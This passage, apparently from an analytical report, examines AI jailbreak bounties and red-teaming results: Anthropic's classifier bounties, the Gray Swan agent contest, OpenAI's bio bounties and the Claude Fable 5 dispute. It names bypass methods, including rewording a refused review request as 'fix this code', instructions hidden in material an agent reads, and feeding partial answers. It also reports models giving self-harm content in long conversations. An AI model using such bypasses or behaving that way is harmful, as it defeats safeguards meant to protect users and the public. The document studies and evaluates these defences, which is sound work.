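Entrants tried to get the guarded model to answer ten questions. The team put the same questions to a model without guardrails and turned its answers into checklists for grading. An entrant's answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers passed. It also gave entrants help that a real attacker would not get. It described the system's design to them and, for most of the program, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

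Entrants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, and nine contained more than six such answers. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report contained five. Only four reports met the threshold on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest.

Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person sent a query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, although the team warns that participants may have overstated their hours.

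The result has two large qualifications. This version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could never have sold it. Also, one report did seem to contain all ten answers. The team traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output, and didn't count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of classifiers but would be misleading in a claim about a product, because an attacker gets the same answers whichever part fails.

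The team replayed a random tenth of the bounty's queries against models with different protections. Even with no guardrails, only about 16% of the queries got an answer that passed the bar, probably because entrants had changed the questions' meaning to get past the filters. Refusal training cut the rate to about 14%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers clearly accounted for most of the reduction, but many of the attempts in those 4,720 hours would have failed even against a model with no guardrails.

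### The public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Entrants had to pass eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. According to Anthropic, one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case that involved feeding the model parts of an answer, and the other two had jailbreaks that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal.

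The two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | Invited bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| System | Early prototype | Apparently the improved version |
| Effect on ordinary users | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals, if it was the improved version |
| Entrants | 183 active, chosen by application | 339, open to anyone |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over one week |
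| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

We can't conclude from the bounty results that Anthropic weakened the classifiers when it reduced false refusals. If a universal jailbreak was equally likely in every hour of both tests, a single one would have turned up in the demo about 44% of the time. The demo's entrants also had better feedback and a different set of questions.

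Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack for two reasons. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have spotted persistent attackers and blocked their methods. Both points are fair, but real attackers also have more than a week. Keeping the system fixed did make the result much easier to interpret.

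Anthropic reports 339 participants in its public challenge, but its chart shows the same number passing the first level. The count therefore seems to leave out everyone who failed that level, and it isn't comparable with the bounty's count of 183.

Anthropic's demo began without a reward. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a critic complaining that the company was getting the community to do its work for free. Anthropic added prizes on the third day, and the first person to pass all eight levels did so on the sixth. The money may have attracted better attackers or kept people trying, or they may have needed six days either way. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it could have reported that nobody had passed all eight levels.

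The automatic grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader. It also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight. This was a sensible check because a single wrong verdict there could have changed the result.

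### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic ran further bounties while it developed the system's successor. The final version has two stages. A classifier that uses very little compute checks the guarded model's activations in every conversation and sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the system would have refused only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

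A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got more than five of eight questions answered at half detail. The table shows the results for the four systems tested. The first is a later implementation of the two-classifier design from the invited bounty, this time guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second is the exchange classifier, which reads each answer in context.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight |
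|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| First two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Entrants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per query of the four systems, and Cunningham and colleagues present this as the strongest robustness they measured. But with so few jailbreaks, the difference could be due to chance. If the final version and the first two-stage version were equally vulnerable, the final version would still have had at most one of their six combined high-risk jailbreaks about half the time. If it were only as vulnerable as the oldest system, a result at least this good would still happen about 15% of the time. The evidence that Anthropic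 greatly reduced cost and false refusals without an obvious loss of resistance is much stronger than the evidence that resistance improved.

According to a footnote, no entrant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the first two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A system can therefore have universal jailbreaks even if its bounty finds none.

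### The Gray Swan competition

Contest organizers can also pay for every break, which makes a null result much less likely. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute did this in March and April 2025 and reported the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Entrants attacked 22 models from eight companies without knowing which was which. Each model worked as an agent with simulated tools, and entrants tried to make it break the rules of its job, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The organizers used a $171,800 prize pool to reward the number of breaks, speed and being first.

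Almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Entrants succeeded against every model on every type of behavior the organizers targeted. The organizers report a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because they calculate it per session, and a session can include many attempts. This rate was 5.7% when entrants attacked through the chat and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read.

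The organizers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Most models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviors when given one attack per behavior, and on nearly all behaviors when given ten. These results add little new information about the models from the contest, since the attacks had already worked there. They are more informative about Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't taken part and were also vulnerable.

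More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attacks. OpenAI's smaller models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attacks succeeded against them at substantially different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and performed better on capability tests, without a matching gain in resistance. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant and barely helped o3-mini. A vendor therefore can't infer from a new model's greater capability that it resists manipulation.

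The contest shows what 2,000 people will find when each success counts toward a prize, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers would have been as easy to break. Most of its scenarios involved getting an agent to break workplace rules, and companies put much more effort into blocking help with weapons.

### OpenAI's biology bounties and the Fable 5 program

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) describe the first two, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* describes the third. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the series into a permanent private program (OpenAI, 2026).

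| Applications opened | Product | Task for one jailbreak | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | A fixed set of biosafety questions | $50,000 |

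All four required entrants to apply or be invited, and to sign a confidentiality agreement. In the first three, only the first person to succeed could receive the full reward. The first two also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several jailbreaks, but the terms for GPT-5.5 mention only discretionary awards for partial success. The GPT-5.5 bounty covered only the Codex Desktop application, according to Heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. If no one had succeeded, that result would not have applied to the same model in ChatGPT.

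The moderation rule also excludes some successful jailbreaks. If an entrant gets all five answers but sets off an alarm on the last one, the jailbreak doesn't qualify, although a real attacker would have the answers and might lose only an account. The rule makes sense if OpenAI wants to find attacks that its monitors miss, but it means that someone may have got all the answers even if no one won.

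OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the outcome of any round. In July 2026 it announced that it was doubling the reward, but didn't say how many people had entered or whether anyone had won. A company might raise the reward because nobody had succeeded, or because someone had and it wanted more reports. The lack of published results therefore doesn't show that nobody found a weakness. During the summer of the first two bounties, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards.

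OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and handles those involving selected kinds of harm through private campaigns.

Anthropic opened its program for Fable 5 on HackerOne in July 2026, after the dispute over the model's safeguards. It asked researchers to submit any cyber jailbreak they found, rather than complete a fixed list of questions. Anthropic proposes to grade each finding by severity, so a jailbreak that works on only some tasks can still count. But the program is unpaid, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so it mostly attracts people who already have another reason to look for jailbreaks.

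Just before the program launched, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model and described the known jailbreaks as minor. That statement predates the program, so it can't count as an outcome, and the launch material gives no figures for reports received or accepted. An open program with no closing date also can't produce a null result unless the company publishes regular totals.

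### What a null result proves

If nobody wins a bounty, entrants did not find a qualifying jailbreak with the time and incentives they had. That rules out a jailbreak so easy that a few hundred motivated people would quickly find it. Grok 4.5 did not meet that standard in FAR.AI's test. How much more the result shows depends on the details of the bounty.

**Skilled hours.** A total number of hours doesn't distinguish one person working 100 hours from 100 people working one hour each. The usual statistical bound from zero successes also counts every hour equally. But attackers learn as they go, and some jailbreaks take one person a long time. The only jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours, by its finder's own estimate. In the first invited bounty, active participants averaged about 26 hours each. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours of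 sustained work by one person, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours won't find it. Some participants surely worked much longer than average, and a vendor should report how many did.

Anthropic's first bounty paid about $92,000 for 4,720 hours, or roughly $20 an hour, excluding almost $3,000 for answering surveys. The demo paid about $15 an hour. Experienced security testers can earn considerably more for ordinary work, with less risk of getting nothing.

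What matters to an entrant deciding whether to start is the expected pay:

> expected pay per hour = reward × chance of winning it / hours of work

Someone who expects to spend 100 hours and has a 10% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $25 an hour. If only the first winner gets paid, each strong competitor lowers that chance. Doubling the reward to $50,000 doubles the expected pay only if it doesn't attract more competitors.

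A finder may also have reasons not to report. The jailbreak could be worth more to a criminal, or the finder might want to keep using it. Someone who wants to build a reputation may prefer to publish, which OpenAI's confidentiality terms forbid. Waiting can also increase the reward. A person who found a biology jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and didn't report it until July could have claimed twice as much, provided it still worked and nobody else had reported it.

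It is hard to say what reward would be high enough, but OpenAI could afford to pay outsiders more. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that search would have cost 14 times the bounty's top reward.

Screening entrants for ethics is reasonable when the questions concern weapons, and it keeps out people the vendor has no reason to trust, including the attackers the guardrails are supposed to stop. It can also exclude skilled people without a track record under their own name, and confidentiality terms deter those who want to publish. The demo avoided these problems by letting anyone in, although its participants had less time and probably included more beginners. An invited bounty followed by an open one gives a better picture than either alone.

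The software developer Simon Willison criticized the first bounty's goal of a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, because one that worked on only some of them would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic paid for such partial jailbreaks, and they must account for nearly all of the $92,000. Willison's objection still applies to the headline, which reported only that nobody had succeeded on all ten.

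The choice of threshold can determine whether a test reports a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. Yet they report none for the final version of their system, even though one jailbreak worked on at least six of the eight questions, because it didn't work on all eight. Six of eight is 75%, which is FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI applied that threshold across 72 requests and used a different judge, so this jailbreak might have failed its test. Claims of "no universal jailbreak" from the two organizations therefore use different criteria.

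Requiring less detail for an attack to count as successful can also make a guardrail look weaker than it is. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers in the first bounty were long or vague texts that happened to contain items on the checklist. Some entrants had replaced the dangerous question with a harmless one on a related subject. Sharma and colleagues thought entrants had mainly exploited the grading, not the classifiers. The team reported results at both half and full detail, which helps readers see how much the outcome depends on the level of detail required.

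### What to publish when a bounty closes

A vendor can describe a bounty's result fully without revealing a single prompt. The closing report should include:

- the exact version of the model and its guardrails, any changes made during the bounty, and the false refusal rate at that time;
- the number of people who applied, got in and actively took part, and how the vendor chose them;
- an estimate of the total hours with the method behind it, and the number of people who spent more than, say, 50 hours;
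- the full rules, including the bar for payment, the feedback entrants received and what they may disclose;
- the top reward and the total amount paid for jailbreaks;
- the number of reports that succeeded on one question, two questions and so on, at more than one level of detail;
- the reports the vendor rejected, with reasons, including any that worked because of a fault outside the classifiers;
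- the time each serious jailbreak took to find;
- any universal jailbreak that people outside the bounty found in the same version.

Sharma and colleagues published most of this for the first invited bounty, so outsiders can criticize it in detail. OpenAI has published the rules and rewards of its biology bounties but apparently none of the results.

The vendor should also commit to a publication date before the bounty opens. Otherwise it can announce only the rounds that nobody wins. If a winning jailbreak still works on that date, the vendor can withhold the method and publish the rest of the results. It should let entrants confirm or dispute the published totals, since a winner left out of the report could not object under a full confidentiality agreement.

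## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and how severe a bypass is

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its evidence of resistance included a bug bounty that had produced no universal jailbreak. Three days later, Anthropic took the model offline for everyone because the US government had learned of a bypass and restricted who could use the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the government considered it a national security threat. An attack success rate can't settle this kind of disagreement because it only measures how often attacks succeed, not how much each one helps the attacker.

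### The launch claims and Pliny's first jailbreak

Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (attempts to train a rival model on its answers). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker model Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The launch post supported its claims with several tests besides the bounty. An unnamed outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, even when testers added one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could restart or rewind whenever the guardrails blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier models, though most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic also disclosed that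 UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, so the search was unfinished when Anthropic reported that nobody had found one.

Within two days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. Pliny posted screenshots and said the method had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It added that Pliny had gotten past the model's conversational refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers.

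Screenshots can't prove which model wrote an answer. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a tester can believe they have broken Fable 5 while reading an answer from Opus 4.8. That may have happened here. Anthropic's point about the classifiers is weaker, because getting past the refusals is still a failure of one guardrail. None of the classifiers that Anthropic listed at launch covers psychological manipulation, so refusal training is the main protection against harmful answers on that topic.

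### How the shutdown happened

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.

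Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before it gave either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off every user. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't explain the government's concern.

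### What the bypass did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gives the fullest description. Anthropic had given her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

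Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the same exchange could also show an attacker what to exploit. Moussouris argues that defenders need this help every day and that giving it is "not a guardrail bypass".

Administration officials described a much more serious bypass, saying Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Tom's Hardware reported. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

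| | Administration officials | Anthropic | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technique produced | The full cyber abilities of Mythos | A few simple flaws and one demonstration of an exploit | Patches and, after manual work, test scripts |
| Whether other models could do it | Other models fell short of the bar Mythos set | Yes, including much weaker ones | Yes, any capable model |
| Whether a guardrail failed | Yes | A borderline case | No |

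Tom's Hardware also linked the ban to a reported red-team test on June 11, in which Mythos broke into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within a few hours. If the report is accurate, it helps explain why officials feared any way of reaching Mythos's abilities through Fable 5. But the report is about what Mythos can do, so it isn't evidence that Amazon's technique gave access to those abilities.

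Anthropic's main defense was a comparison of Fable 5 with other models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers very little they didn't already have.

The comparison doesn't show what the technique could have done with harder examples. Models may remember publicly known flaws from their training data, and weaker models could presumably spot the planted ones because they were simple. A more informative test would use code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 refused to review that code but patched the flaws when asked to fix the code, the technique would give access to Mythos-level skill. Anthropic concluded that the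 technique exposed no such skill, but its published account doesn't describe such a test.

Anthropic's description also changed. On June 12 the company mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and on June 30 it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts that test patches. The code and the scripts may be the same thing, since one way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw, but readers can't tell without the paper.

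### What outsiders could not check

Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Her reading is detailed and she has long experience in the field, but the vendor had chosen her, and nobody else could check what she had left out. Her review didn't persuade the White House. Kahn cites an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made the conflict worse.

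About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including some with downloadable weights, could review code in much the same way. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper. So although the letter strongly suggests that defenders value these models highly, it is weak evidence of what Amazon found.

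Even less is known about the government's evidence. In a PBS interview by Sy and Hudgins, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said officials had released few specifics about what had alarmed them. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler named CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, as the body that assesses models, and confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said such restrictions need a transparent process with clear rules.

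Amazon could have answered many of the open questions at little risk, because the flaws were already public or planted in test code, and the key phrase soon appeared in headlines. A short account could have included how many programs were tested, how often each request worked, which steps people did by hand and what the other models did with the same code. Outsiders also don't know whether the other five companies found the same technique or different ones.

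### Patching one bypass or preventing all of them

WIRED reported a demand that Anthropic make bypasses impossible. Sacks publicly described a narrower condition, saying the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Testers can check whether a patch stops a known technique, but no test could confirm that every bypass is impossible.

Anthropic replied that perfect resistance probably isn't possible for any provider and that holding the industry to this standard would stop nearly all new releases. It has an interest in saying so, but its competitor OpenAI concedes much the same. Moussouris went further, arguing that even this one behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because blocking it would make the model worse at repairing code.

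### What the 99% measures

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. On June 30 the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's announcement cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaching people who aren't supposed to have it.

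Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop reported the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters for a persistent attacker. If up to 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, an attacker might have an even chance of success after about 70 attempts. At 0.1%, it would take about 700.

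The figure covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic didn't publish the number of test prompts or how much their wording differed from Amazon's. It also doesn't measure how much harm the classifier prevents. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The block matters only if the technique could also have found flaws that Opus 4.8 can't, and Anthropic says there is no sign of that in the report.

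Some of the blocks may also be mistakes. Anthropic's list of harmless uses, which its classifiers aren't meant to stop, includes "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities in code", which is close to what Amazon's researchers asked for. A classifier that blocks an honest programmer's request for such a fix would raise both the 99% figure and the false-refusal rate. Anthropic could separate the two by reporting how often the classifier blocks the first request for a patch and how often it blocks the later steps toward an exploit.

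Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but it gave no rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that defenders do this kind of work every day, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Her earlier prediction was half right, since Anthropic could block the technique, at least as Amazon had described it, but the fix made defenders' work harder.

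Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, which benefits from this verdict, published it without the number of attempts or the range of attacks. The verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got past, so it isn't evidence that the fix improved anything. It also seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony, because Kessler had cited CAISI when asked who had analyzed the risk. The two statements could both be true if the government was concerned about how much damage Mythos-level skill could do, rather than how easily people could get past Fable 5's guardrails.

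### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depends on which kind of blocked request it let through. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
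| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, studying past flaws | Allow, though some will be blocked by mistake |

The safety margin consists of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, including some from the last two groups. An attacker who fools the classifier slightly may get through only requests in this margin, and Anthropic calls that a minor jailbreak. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which get one kind of dangerous help, are more severe, and universal jailbreaks are more severe still. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in the minor category.

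This is a sensible way to design a classifier, and a single bypass doesn't necessarily lead to danger. But it also lets the vendor answer almost any finding by saying that the request was in the margin. A user can see that the system blocked a request, but not whether it was in the margin or was one the classifier exists to stop. Anthropic published its detailed list only after the dispute, when it already knew what Amazon had found. A vendor that publishes such a list before launch can't later change the margin to include an embarrassing result.

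The list also complicates Anthropic's account. Most of Amazon's results do belong in the margin, because finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use. But exploit development is high-risk dual use, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. In one case the technique produced code that demonstrated an exploit. The weakest models could write the same code, which is a good reason to call the damage small, but by Anthropic's own list the guardrail should have stopped it.

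### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Jailbreak counts don't capture these differences in severity, because a trick that reaches only the safety margin and a universal jailbreak each add one to the total. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for AI jailbreaks, reported 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The drop suggests progress, although the suspension cut short the testing of Fable 5.

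Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to grade them, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The published draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
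- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, once the attacker has the recipe.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the recipe. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

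The first and third axes concern different skills. A jailbreak might produce output that only a security expert could use but require no skill at prompting, or the reverse.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if nobody can block it soon.

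Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that led to the same behavior today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner can now find Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

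The severity rating of Amazon's finding depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. On Anthropic's account, the technique gave attackers nothing new, so it rates CJS-0 and the other axes don't count, even though the technique is only three words long and now widely known. On the officials' account, it opened up everything Mythos can do and would probably score near the top. Even a capability gain of 1 instead of 0 would make the other axes count and could raise the level considerably. Assessors can't use the scale to resolve the dispute without a way to check what the technique adds.

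### Objections to the scale

Anthropic, which first drafted the scale, has a stake in the scores. It wrote the draft weeks after the government had pulled its product over a jailbreak, and the rule that scoring ends when capability gain is zero matches the defense it made on June 12. Amazon reported the finding, invests in Anthropic and is helping to develop the scale. None of this makes the rules wrong, and the ban on lowering a calculated level limits a vendor's discretion. But a vendor that scores jailbreaks of its own product can still choose a low capability gain at the start. Outside assessors would need to set that score, or at least see enough evidence to challenge it.

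A more basic problem is that the baseline moves. Comparing a jailbreak with what other tools already offer helps in deciding how urgently to respond, because an attacker gains little if a free tool does the same job, but it is a poor measure of whether a guardrail works. As other models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even if the vendor fixes nothing. A competitor with weak guardrails also lowers the score, because what its model will do becomes part of the baseline. If several companies each cite the others' models as the baseline, all of them can report low severity while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

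A fair comparison would give the weaker models the same code, instructions and number of attempts as the jailbroken model. A weaker model might find the same flaw only after 50 attempts, or only when someone shows it the right file, while the jailbroken model finds it at once in a million lines of code. The draft already lowers the capability gain if an expert has to pick the useful answers out of many bad ones.

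Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a confidential universal jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts but takes great skill to use might score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0, or 8. An easy, widely known trick that helps slightly with a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4, or 10. Assessors could correct this by raising the first jailbreak's level, but the draft leaves that to their judgment. Confidential techniques also score lower, so the vendor benefits when a reporter stays silent, even though someone else may soon find the same technique.

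A vendor should therefore report both the attack success rate and the severity of a bypass. For Amazon's finding, the report should state that Fable 5 refused the direct request, complied with a reworded one on a given share of programs, and revealed only flaws that a named set of weaker models also found under the same conditions. Readers could then judge separately how well the guardrail held and how dangerous the bypass was, and could repeat the comparison later against a new baseline.

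Anthropic has tied the scale to a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks. It promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes for these once it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A deadline for each level would let outsiders check whether Anthropic responds on time. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so a biology jailbreak of the same model would need different rules.

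### Claims after the model's return

In July, Pliny claimed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. If real, it would be far more serious than anything in the June dispute. To prove it, Pliny would need to show one method working on most of a list of tasks that the classifiers are supposed to block, with records proving that Fable 5, not Opus 4.8, gave the answers. Screenshots of a few striking answers wouldn't be enough. The date also matters, because Anthropic changed the classifiers again in August.

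FAR.AI's null result from mid-July doesn't refute Pliny's claim, since FAR.AI tested 1,500 static variants, while Pliny could adapt to the model's replies. Pliny and others could submit such a jailbreak through Anthropic's HackerOne program, but the public won't know the verdict unless someone publishes it. Neither Pliny's claim nor FAR.AI's result carries over to Fable 5.2.

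## How other guardrails have fared after release

Few guardrails get as much public scrutiny as Fable 5's did. For most products, evidence of how well the guardrails hold up after launch comes from cases of harm to ordinary users, vendors' investigations of misuse, and outsiders' tests of the released product.

### Ordinary users in long conversations

ChatGPT's guardrails for people in crisis should keep the model from giving self-harm instructions and steer the person toward help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several layers. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to withhold such instructions and respond with empathy. Classifiers block answers that break these rules, with stricter protection for minors. ChatGPT refers anyone who expresses suicidal intent to a crisis line and suggests a break during very long sessions.

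In the same post, OpenAI conceded that these guardrails "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later it gives an answer the guardrails should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked.

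OpenAI made the admission on August 26, 2025, while a wrongful-death lawsuit against it was in the news. Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI's post doesn't name the case, but it gives "recent heartbreaking cases" as the reason for publishing sooner than planned. The post is better evidence of a general weakness than the lawsuit, which is an allegation about one user, because the admission went against OpenAI's own interests.

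*ADVERSA* tested conversations of at most ten rounds, and models mostly settled into refusing as the conversation went on. OpenAI's statement seems to conflict with that result, but it describes failures after many messages over a long period. It also concerns people in distress, who aren't trying to defeat a guardrail and may never send a message that looks like an attack. A vendor that claims its guardrails hold in long conversations should therefore state how long its longest test conversations were.

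About a week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a 120-day plan. The company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and introduce parental controls within a month. After a later update to GPT-5, The Decoder reported that the model's score on suicide-related responses had risen from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI considered it more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

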